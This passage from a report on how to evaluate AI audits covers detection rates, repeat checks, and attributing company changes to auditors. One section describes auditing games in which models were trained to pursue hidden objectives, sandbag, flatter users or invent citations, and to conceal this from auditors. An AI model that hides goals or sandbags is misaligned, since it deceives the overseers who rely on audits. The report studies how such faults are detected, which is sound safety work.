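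An evaluator can measure the gap by asking readers and auditors whether the same statements are true of an audit, such as "The auditor tested the models that staff use internally" and "The auditor would have noticed if the company had hidden a system". If 70 per cent of readers think the second is true of a level 1 audit, most of them have misunderstood it. If the public expects too much, auditors should explain their limits better, but sometimes the public is right to expect a check that auditors don't yet perform.

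### Better measures of confidence

A good test of warranted confidence is whether people trust a strong audit more than a weak one. Researchers could show randomly chosen groups the same clean verdict on the same system, but tell one group that the auditor had four days and the other that it had six months and access to internal records. Each person would estimate the chance of a serious fault before and after reading the verdict. If the weak audit would find 60 per cent of serious faults and the strong one 90 per cent, people who start at 30 per cent should end near 15 and 4 per cent respectively. If both groups end at 10 per cent, the group shown the weak audit is too confident and the other too cautious, even though average confidence looks about right. Researchers should also tell a third group that the auditor found a fault, to check that this lowers confidence.

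Some evidence suggests that people can use graded information. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people a hypothetical smart fridge and voice assistant with labels for low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. Trust rose with each level, and participants were willing to pay more for products with higher levels. The labels described the product, not how thoroughly anyone had checked it, so the study does not show whether people would respond the same way to the AI Assurance Levels.

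Pfeuffer also found that people trusted products without a label about as much as those with the intermediate one. If labels are voluntary, a company with a poor rating can gain trust by not displaying it. Stating that a product has no certificate might reduce this advantage, since de Almeida and colleagues found that people trusted an uncertified system less when they also saw a certified one. That could be unfair to a safe product that no auditor has had time to examine, so a company refusing an audit is a better reason for suspicion than a product not having had one.

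Another measure is whether readers understand what a report concludes. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report would make a good test, because METR agreed with the report's conclusion but did not agree that its evidence was adequate. Readers who remember only the agreement will be too reassured about Anthropic's next model, and those who remember only the criticism may think METR considered the current model dangerous. An evaluator could ask readers about both points a week after they read the review, since people often remember a verdict but forget its conditions.

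Another possible measure is whether insurers, buyers and regulators rely on audits, because a mistake can cost them money or let a dangerous product through. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that independent certification could give buyers, regulators and investors a signal to act on. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems and settle which AI risks insurers will cover. These proposals do not show that anyone yet relies on audits in this way. Evidence would include an insurer that charges less after a level 2 audit than after a level 1 audit, a hospital that rejects a product because of an auditor's finding, or a regulator that opens an investigation based on an audit report.

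Professional reliance can still be misplaced. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors with a great deal to lose relied on credit ratings that were far too favourable to mortgage securities. A purchasing department may ask for an audit certificate just to complete its file. The evaluator should ask the buyer or insurer which part of the report it used, and what price or terms it would have offered if the auditor had found a serious fault.

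## Did the auditor find the faults that were there?

If an auditor misses the most dangerous fault, acting on the audit may do harm, because engineers will work through the listed faults and managers will assume that the rest of the system is sound.

The length of the list can't settle whether this has happened, because it depends on both the system and the auditor:

expected findings = existing faults × detection rate

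An auditor who reports four faults may have found four of the five in a system, or four of forty. The two reports could look the same, even though the first system has one undetected fault and the second has 36.

To estimate a detection rate, an evaluator has to decide what to count. An auditor who finds nine confusing error messages but misses the tenth fault, a way to switch off the safety filter, has a detection rate of 90 per cent, so serious faults need a separate rate. False alarms matter too, because an auditor who reported every suspicion would miss very few faults but waste much of the company's time.

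### Planting known faults

The most direct test is to plant faults in a system and count how many the auditor finds. AI researchers call this an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and other teams search for it without knowing what it is.

In a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, teams searched for the hidden objective of a model that had learned to pursue high scores in training rather than what its developers wanted, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. With only four attempts, that result is compatible with a true detection rate of anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. All four teams were also looking for the same fault, so their success is weak evidence that auditors would find others.

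In another 2025 game, auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers failed to identify models that were "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on tests.

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start each attempt without that knowledge, which is one reason Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* proposes them as substitutes. A single agent found the hidden objective in Anthropic's game in 13 per cent of attempts. When it failed, it had often stuck to an early guess. The success rate rose to 42 per cent when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. They had used the same game while developing the agent, so both figures may overstate its ability. A different agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours,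 but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

AuditBench is a much larger test, in which Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included inventing citations, flattering users and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to disclose it, which produced 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

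| Models and tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All models, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| All models, best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest group of models, average across tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group of models, average across tools | 22.2% |

In the best tool, a second AI model writes the openings of many texts, and the target model continues them outside its usual chat format. The continuations may reveal what the target learned to hide in conversation. But on the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

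The detection rate also depended heavily on the behaviour. Using chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users who were wrong in only 17. When it could also read results from Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in many scenarios, it found the habit of agreeing in 41 runs and the concern for animals in only 37. An auditor therefore has no single detection rate, and an average over many kinds of fault may be a poor guide to how often it finds the kind that worries a particular buyer.

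Some evidence misled the agent. One technique altered a model's internal processing to make it more honest, but the model often reported faults it did not have, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. The benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model, because every model in it had a planted behaviour and the agent knew there was something to find.

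Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Narrow training changes a small part of a model and can leave readable traces, whereas a real fault may develop across more of the model. The method of planting can also favour a particular tool. For example, asking a model to continue a text worked best on models that had learned their planted behaviour from documents, with success rates above 80 per cent.

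Two features of the test, however, probably made the faults harder to find. The models had learned not to confess, which is not the case with ordinary faults, and the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger agent would probably find more faults, although a stronger target might also hide more.

Auditing games are therefore better for comparing auditors and tools than for predicting what share of real faults an audit will catch. Failure in a game is more informative than success. If an auditor can't find planted sandbagging, its report of no sandbagging deserves little weight, but finding it doesn't prove the auditor would find real sandbagging.

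The games so far have tested models, but companies also have faults in their records and procedures. With the directors' consent, an inspector could remove an incident from a copy of the safety log and see whether the auditor notices the gap.

### Checking a sample again

Where nobody can plant a fault, a second auditor can repeat part of the work. The best evidence on repeat checks comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator.

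Gujarat had required a yearly pollution audit of such factories since 1996, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for new rules:

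- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor's fee, 45,000 rupees on average, came from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

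Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old rules. They found that 59 per cent of readings for particles in boiler smoke were above the legal limit, while the auditors had reported 7 per cent. The auditors had apparently invented results that would attract no attention, since 73 per cent of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings.

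Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced false reports of this kind by about 80 per cent. The published estimates also allow a rough calculation of the detection rate:

| | Over the limit in repeat checks | Over the limit in auditors' reports | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 44.3% | 15.5% | 35% |
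| New rules | 38.5% | 33.1% | 86% |

The last column compares totals rather than matching individual readings, so it is approximate. But the difference is very large, and lack of skill does not explain it, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the factories under the new rules.

Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The drop was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, which faced the most severe penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of these factories started far above the limit and stayed above it. An evaluator who counted only compliant readings would have missed the improvement.

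Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each rule contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. They estimate costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They warn that the gains might fade if the checkers began to collude with the auditors.

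The Illinois law on frontier AI keeps part of the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, because developers choose and pay their own auditors.

Repeat checks are also harder in AI. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two AI auditors can reasonably disagree about whether a staff survey supports a company's conclusion. The company may also have changed the model before the second auditor arrives. Repeat checks will work best for audit questions with a definite answer, such as how often a filter blocks a fixed set of requests.

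### Estimating what two auditors both missed

When two auditors examine the same system independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many faults neither found. Suppose auditor A finds 20 faults, auditor B finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. B found half of A's faults, which suggests that B finds about half of all the faults in the system. If B's 15 faults are half of the total, the system has 30 faults, and since the auditors found 25 together, they both missed 5.

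estimated total = (faults A found × faults B found) / faults both found = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

The calculation assumes that the auditors work independently, that all faults are about equally easy to find, that the reported faults are real, and that someone can tell when both auditors have found the same one. Any of these assumptions can easily fail in an AI audit:

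| What goes wrong | Effect on the example |
|---|---|
| Both auditors run the same public tests, so they share 14 findings | The estimate falls to about 21, as if they had found everything |
| The auditors concentrate on different parts of the system, so they share only 3 findings | The estimate rises to 100 |
| Another 20 faults are in records that neither auditor could see | The estimate stays at 30, but the true total is 50 |
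| Five findings on each list that the other auditor did not report are false alarms | The estimate is 30, but the real findings alone would suggest 15 |

Hidden records are probably the most serious of these problems for AI, because a company may give all its outside auditors the same limited access. Matching the findings can also be difficult. In AuditBench, one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for flattery. If another auditor had described the enthusiasm correctly, an evaluator might not have realised that both had seen the same fault. Counting 8 shared findings instead of 10 would raise the estimated number of missed faults from 5 to about 10.

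Even if every assumption holds, the estimate can be well off by chance when the lists are this short. The true total in the example could plausibly be from 25 to about 36.

The overlap is still useful as a warning. If two competent auditors examined the same material and their lists of faults hardly overlap, many faults probably remain and the company should pay for more testing. A large overlap is weaker evidence that few faults remain, since both auditors may have missed the same ones.

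### What later incidents reveal

An incident after a clean report can reveal a kind of fault that every auditor missed. Before counting the fault against the auditor, the evaluator should check that it existed at the time of the audit, and that the auditor had agreed to look for that kind of fault and had enough access to find it.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face-recognition systems for years without comparing demographic groups. The institute therefore missed that Asian and African American people could be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. It first compared groups in 2019, after an outside audit called Gender Shades had exposed the problem. The institute's earlier tests may have measured what they set out to measure very accurately, but a second laboratory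 that repeated them would have got the same results and missed the same fault.

An evaluator who looks only at incidents can also underrate a good auditor. Suppose an auditor finds 90 of a system's 100 faults, the company repairs all 90, and the other 10 cause incidents. The auditor missed the fault behind every incident, so the evaluator would put its detection rate at zero. The evaluator has to count the repaired faults too to get the true rate of 90 per cent.

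A year without incidents is weak evidence that an auditor missed nothing, because a serious fault may not have caused visible harm yet. Waiting for an incident is unacceptable when the risk is catastrophic, so near misses are more useful evidence. For example, Anthropic found three hacking incidents in its test runs in 2026, and an evaluator could ask whether any outside auditor had examined those test environments beforehand and what it had concluded.

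### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required audits of some AI systems for longer than Illinois has, and its experience shows that faults can be missed before an auditor starts work. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group defined by race or sex. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city sets no minimum ratio, and the law does not require employers to act on a disparity (*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 2024).

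Researchers had found only nineteen audits after six months. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had collected 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although, according to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated tools.

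Most of the missing companies may not have broken the law. It applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. In an earlier search, Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or believes it is exempt. Nobody can therefore use the published audits to estimate what share of the bias auditors have found in the city's hiring tools.

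About 16 per cent of the published audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, which cannot show how the tool treats people. An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, even if none of the data comes from its own hiring.

Missing information about applicants is a more common problem, and 83 per cent of the audits reported it. Suppose an auditor knows of 100 women, 45 of whom advanced, and that half of the men advanced. The ratio for women is 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall to 45 out of 150 and the ratio to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar worst cases for each group in turn and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed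 that the applicants with missing information had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

One auditor judged whether tools "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which it failed one. The tools may have been fair, the auditor may have been lenient, or employers may have dropped the tools that failed and published nothing. The auditors as a group did not approve everything, since 53 per cent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8.

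It is also hard to say when an auditor has made a mistake, because the law leaves so much open. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to a tool, what evidence to collect, how to interpret that evidence, or whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool and both comply with the law.

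In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. The agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If all 17 are real and include the one the agency identified, the agency found at most 6 per cent of the problems. Some of the 17 may not be violations, but differences of judgement probably don't explain the whole gap. The agency had not used its own formal workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

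The Comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the agency. The calls worked like planted faults because the staff knew where each one should have gone. This routing failure was a serious weakness, since the agency relied on complaints to find violations.

The agency agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised better handling of complaints, staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The Comptroller could test whether these changes work by repeating the calls and comparing the two offices' reviews of a new set of audits.

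### Who checks the auditors?

In finance, the United States has a permanent body for this purpose, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under this private nonprofit corporation, which decides who may perform these audits, carries out investigations and sets fines.

In 2022, Raji and colleagues argued for an AI audit board modelled on the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues have since proposed an "auditor of auditors" that would set standards for AI auditors, subject to government approval, and check whether auditors meet them. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To prevent the AI industry, the auditors or a single government from controlling this body, Brundage and colleagues recommend several funding sources, a board with many members from outside both industries, and a role for several governments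 in appointing and removing board members.

One suggested inspection method is to have a separate auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Equal access makes the comparison fair, because any additional faults the second auditor finds can't be due to better information. But if the company withheld something from the first auditor, the second will miss it too. The inspector should therefore sometimes demand more access than the original auditor had, to find out what the restrictions concealed.

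Repeating whole audits would produce useful numbers slowly. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, but only six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026. If each had one large audit a year and the inspector repeated 20 per cent of them, that would be about one a year. The inspector would learn more by repeating a random fifth of the tests in every audit.

The experiment in Gujarat is good evidence that repeat checks can improve audits when auditors are also paid and assigned independently. It also gives tentative evidence that repeat checks help on their own. Late in the experiment, auditors under the old rules reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a repeat check, probably because they realised that it could happen again.

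Evidence about the PCAOB itself is less direct. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries whose governments blocked inspections. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. They may have become better at finding problems, but they may just have become more cautious about giving a client a clean report.

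Inspection can also encourage the paperwork that Michael Power criticised. If inspectors mainly look for missing signatures and incomplete files, auditors will spend more time on their files and possibly less on the client. An inspector of AI auditors would give them a better incentive by scoring them on planted faults and repeated tests. It could also publish detection rates for different kinds of fault, which insurers and buyers need to judge how much a clean report should reassure them.

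## How can a change be attributed to the auditor?

A company can repair a serious fault a month after an auditor finds it, even if the audit didn't cause the repair. To find out whether it did, an evaluator has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what the company would have done without the audit.

Five rival explanations are common:

| Rival explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
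|---|---|---|
| Plans already made | Engineers had scheduled the repair before the auditor arrived | A dated plan or budget |
| A new law | A legislature had made the repair compulsory | Companies covered by the law changed and others did not |
| Bad press | A newspaper had exposed the fault | Work began after the article but before the audit |
| Competitors | Another company had advertised a safer product | Sales staff asked for the change |
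| Technical progress | Newer models make fewer mistakes of every kind | Faults that the auditor never mentioned also became rarer |

An auditor can also have influence through some of these. If a journalist learned of the fault from the auditor's report, the bad press is an effect of the audit. It is a rival explanation only if the newspaper would have published the story anyway.

An auditor may also affect only the timing of a company's action. Suppose engineers had planned a repair for December but made it in June because of an audit. Users would have a safer product six months earlier, but an evaluator who asked only whether the company would ever have made the repair would conclude that the auditor had no influence.

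### Comparing over time and between companies

Suppose an auditor reports that a company's chatbot gives dangerous answers to 40 of every 1,000 questions about medicines. A year later the figure is 20. Over the same year, an unaudited competitor's figure fell from 36 to 28.

A before-and-after comparison credits the audit with the whole fall of 20. A comparison of the two companies at the end of the year credits it with 8. Both are misleading, because the first ignores whatever improved the competitor's chatbot and the second ignores where each company started. The method called difference-in-differences uses all four numbers:

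effect = (audited after − audited before) − (unaudited after − unaudited before)

= (20 − 40) − (28 − 36) = −12

The estimate is therefore 12 fewer dangerous answers per 1,000 questions. It rests on the assumption that the two chatbots would have improved equally without the audit, which economists call parallel trends. Nobody can confirm this directly, but figures from earlier years help to check it. If the audited company had been improving twice as fast as its competitor for two years before the audit, the estimate probably overstates the auditor's effect.

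The choice of company can also make an audit seem more effective than it was. Auditors often examine a company just after an unusually bad result. Such results are partly bad luck, so the next result would probably be better even without an audit.

The comparison underestimates the audit's effect if the competitor reads the audit report and repairs its own chatbot. Suppose this accounts for 5 points of the competitor's 8-point improvement. Without the audit, each company would have improved by 3 points, so the true effect on the audited company is 17 points rather than 12.

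### The second audit of face-analysis systems

The best-known attempt to measure an AI audit's influence concerns Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested whether commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii could tell if a photograph showed a man or a woman. They ran the tests on more than 1,200 photographs in May 2017 and published the results in February 2018. The systems misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but at least 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

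Raji and Buolamwini (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had not named, Amazon and the smaller Kairos.

| Company | Named in the original audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for everyone, 2017 | Error for everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
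| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | Not measured | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | Not measured | 8.7% |

Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos, the unnamed companies, in 2017. Without that baseline, an evaluator can't calculate a difference-in-differences or conclude that only the named companies improved. Raji and Buolamwini write that they can draw no conclusion about how quickly the unnamed companies improved.

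The missing numbers could change the estimate substantially. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 percentage points. If Amazon's rate had been 31.4 per cent all along, the estimated effect of the audit would be IBM's entire improvement. If Amazon had started at 40 per cent, the estimate would be about 9 points, and at 49 per cent it would be close to zero.

The result for Megvii is harder to attribute to causes other than the audit. Its error rate fell by 30.4 points. For Amazon's to have fallen as much, it would have had to start at about 62 per cent, which is worse than guessing. If Amazon's system was no worse than guessing in 2017, and the two companies would have improved equally without the audit, the audit's estimated effect on Megvii's error rate is a reduction of at least 12 points.

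That assumption is doubtful because Raji and Buolamwini did not choose the unnamed companies at random. They included Amazon because police were using its technology, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Kairos therefore knew about the audit and may have started improving its system because of it. Amazon complained that the second test did not use the latest version of its product, but a retest a couple of months later found no improvement, according to Biometric Update.

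The largest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, but this does not rule out general technical progress as the cause. The systems already made almost no mistakes about lighter-skinned men, so progress of any kind would have reduced errors mainly for the other groups.

IBM had also started work before it saw the results, according to Ruchir Puri, a senior IBM engineer. He told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model was not specifically a response to the audit. That would put the start around May or June 2017, about half a year before Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their paper on 19 December. Puri had a reason to present IBM as already dealing with the problem, but if he was right, the audit did not prompt the project. It probably did affect how IBM tested the model,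 since Puri said the company had used Buolamwini's benchmark to answer her questions.

A before-and-after comparison has to use the same method both times, or a change in how the company counts mistakes may look like an effect of the audit. For example, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was more than 99 per cent confident.

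IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Microsoft and Megvii may have acted partly to keep up with IBM. Raji and Buolamwini see this competitive pressure as an advantage of naming several competitors in the same audit, so its effects should count as part of the audit's influence.

Gender Shades probably sped up the improvements and influenced how companies tested for bias, but the evidence does not show how many percentage points of improvement the audit caused. Gender Shades is also not typical. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators and others, and found that only some audits led to the accountability their auditors sought. An evaluator who studied only famous audits would overestimate how much auditors usually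 achieve.

### An Iranian protest slogan

Meta's Oversight Board has tried to measure its own influence from public data. In January 2023 it ruled on a Facebook post that used the Farsi phrase "marg bar" about Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Khamenei. The phrase literally means "death to", but protesters also use it to mean "down with". The Board asked Meta to allow "marg bar Khamenei" in the context of protests in Iran and to lift penalties on users whose posts it had wrongly removed. Meta said it had done so but gave the Board no proof.

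Shiffman and colleagues therefore compared two collections of public posts from 17 July to 17 October 2022 that contained the slogan. Memetica, a research consultancy, made the first collection in October 2022, and the Board's staff made the second after Meta said it had acted. Shiffman and colleagues assumed that Meta had removed and later restored any post that appeared only in the second collection.

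They report nearly 30 per cent more posts on Instagram after the decision, and no statistically significant change on Facebook. However, their appendix supports a smaller increase on Instagram. The first collection had 94 Instagram posts and the second had 102, a rise of 9 per cent. The staff then excluded ten accounts, with one post each, because the accounts had disappeared by the second collection and the staff could not tell why. This leaves 84 posts in the first collection and a rise of 21 per cent.

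The exclusion raises the estimate. The staff compared 31 accounts in the first collection with 43 in the second, according to the published counts, so they left out accounts that had disappeared but kept those that had newly appeared.

Their statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the Instagram result, but it can't rule out other causes. Some users may have won ordinary appeals, and others may have made a private account public. Shiffman and colleagues acknowledge they cannot confidently attribute the rise solely to Meta restoring posts after the recommendation. They also date the second collection to May 2022, before the posts existed. This is presumably a misprint, but it leaves readers unsure how long these other causes had to affect the result.

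The Facebook result doesn't show that Meta ignored the recommendation there. Twenty Facebook posts appeared only in the second collection, slightly more than the 18 on Instagram, and another 14 Facebook posts had disappeared. But most of the twenty came from a single group with 55,000 members. The test compared groups and pages with one another rather than total posts, so a large change in one group had little effect on the result.

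A comparison group would have made the study much stronger. The staff could have collected posts from the same protests that used a different slogan, one the recommendation did not cover. If those posts had increased by 15 per cent over the same period, only about 6 percentage points of the 21 per cent rise on Instagram could be credited to the Board.

### Breast cancer posts without a total

In another case, Meta supplied internal data. Its automated system had removed an Instagram post from Brazil that showed signs of breast cancer, mistaking it for prohibited nudity. In January 2021 the Board asked Meta to get better at recognising such posts when the image had text over it. Meta improved the system in July 2021 and later reported that, over 30 days in 2023, 2,500 posts went to human reviewers instead of being removed automatically because of the improvement. A new system for recognising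 health content sent reviewers another 1,000.

The Board asked Meta how many breast cancer posts it had removed in total, even if only in Brazil or in Portuguese, but Meta did not say. The 2,500 posts would be half of the total if its automated system would otherwise have removed 5,000 that month, but only 1 per cent if it would have removed 250,000. Meta also did not report what the reviewers decided. If they removed 2,400 of the 2,500 posts, only 100 stayed up because of the change.

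Meta also could not add up the posts it had saved since 2021, because its data retention rules had required it to delete the older records. A board that wants to measure an effect over several years therefore has to ask the company, before the change begins, to keep the data.

To credit the Board with saving the 2,500 posts, an evaluator has to establish both that the new system saved them and that the Board's recommendation led Meta to build it. Meta could estimate the new system's effect very accurately by running the old and new systems on the same posts and comparing the results. But that comparison would not show that the Board caused the change, because Meta might have improved the system without it.

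### Experiments on the expectation of an audit

An experiment can account for most rival explanations at once. If a lottery decides who will face an audit, new laws, press coverage and technical progress should affect those selected and those not selected about equally. The Gujarat experiment used random assignment to compare two ways of auditing factories. Other researchers have used random assignment to measure changes made in anticipation of an audit.

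*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. In 283 of them, officials learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would examine the project. The policy raised the chance of an audit from about 4 per cent to almost 100 per cent. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting, so dishonest officials risked public shame even though prosecutions were rare.

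Olken measured corruption independently of the auditors' findings. Engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. The team also built test roads to find out how much material gets lost in honest construction. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent.

Expecting an audit reduced the share of missing money by eight percentage points. Since the average across all villages was 24 per cent, this implies a fall from about 28 to 20 per cent. The auditors' reports would have shown little of this effect, because most of their findings concerned procedure and few could have proved theft. The audits also led officials to give more of the construction jobs to their own relatives.

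Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries since 2003 to choose which municipalities to audit. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent. This effect is smaller than Olken's eight percentage points, because it is 8 per cent of the existing level of corruption. According to an earlier version of the paper, they compared municipalities that had already been audited with municipalities facing their first audit. Both groups had the same chance of being drawn, so the earlier audit was the only systematic difference between them.

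We can't attribute the entire fall to anticipation, since an audit might also help voters remove a corrupt mayor. Using a statistical model of how mayors behave, Avis and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the fall to the fear of legal consequences. That fear had some basis, because a past audit made legal action 20 per cent more likely. The researchers found no reduction in mismanagement, perhaps because a threat can discourage theft but does not make an official more competent.

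In municipalities with local media, corruption also fell by 7.5 per cent when one more neighbouring municipality was audited, presumably because mayors heard about the audit. Comparing audited places with unaudited ones can therefore understate the effect of audits, since some of the unaudited places improved because of them too. Olken anticipated this problem and assigned audits to whole subdistricts rather than single villages.

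Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig that better isolates the effect of expecting an audit. In May 2009 the Brazilian audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen by lottery, a year later. The share of purchases that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent.

### What limits the lesson for AI companies

These experiments are good evidence that people behave better when they expect an audit, but AI companies might not respond to the same degree. The main difficulty in testing this is that there are so few AI companies. Suppose a lottery assigned audits to three of the six companies that signed the White House accord. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if all three audited companies improved more than the other three, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of getting that result by luck alone.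 If one company broke the pattern, the experiment would provide very little evidence that the audits had an effect.

The companies also watch one another closely, much as Brazilian mayors do, so a published audit of one may change how the others behave. Laws can remove the comparison group, as Illinois will in 2028, when its audit requirement starts applying to every large developer on the same day.

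Auditors' powers differ too. Brazilian mayors feared prosecution and Javanese officials feared shame in front of their neighbours, whereas METR can't punish anyone and a company may redact part of METR's findings. The outcome is also much harder to measure for AI. Olken could dig up a road and estimate what it had cost, but no one has a comparable way to measure how much catastrophic risk an AI model poses.

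An experiment inside a single company is more promising. Suppose a company has 60 safety controls, such as filters and monitoring systems, each with a team responsible for it. The company picks 30 by lottery and tells their teams that an embedded evaluator will test the controls in a month. The evaluator then tests all 60. If the selected controls fail 10 per cent of the tests and the others fail 25 per cent, expecting the test probably caused the difference. Colleagues may warn one another, so it would be safer to select whole departments, as Olken selected whole subdistricts. The experiment would measure the effect only on faults the evaluator can test for, and the company would have to repeat it to show whether the effect lasts.

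### Process tracing, step by step

Most evaluators will have to explain one change at one company, without random assignment or a comparison group. They can use process tracing, a method from political science, which involves working out what evidence each possible cause would have left.

The evaluator starts with a narrow claim, such as "Gender Shades led Microsoft to collect new training photographs", and writes down the main rival explanations, such as "Microsoft had already decided to collect them". Before looking at the records, the evaluator lists the evidence they would expect to find if each explanation were true. This keeps them from treating whatever they find as support for the auditor.

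The evaluator then collects the evidence and judges how much each item favours one explanation over the other. Some evidence matters mainly when it is present and some mainly when it is absent:

| Evidence | If the evaluator finds it | If a thorough search does not find it |
|---|---|---|
| The people who made the decision knew of the audit | Influence is possible | Influence is very unlikely |
| An engineer's message from the time gives the audit as the reason | Strong support for influence | Slight doubt, since people often don't write down their reasons |
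| A funded plan for the same change, dated before the audit | Strong evidence against influence | Some support for influence |
| The company thanks the auditor in public | Slight support, since thanks cost little | Almost no effect |

A formula makes the reasoning explicit:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the auditor had influence / chance of it if not)

Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds that the auditor influenced a change. An engineer's message crediting the audit might exist in 40 per cent of cases where the auditor had influence and in 2 per cent of cases where it did not. Finding such a message multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability of influence from 50 to 95 per cent. Not finding one lowers the probability from 50 to only 38 per cent.

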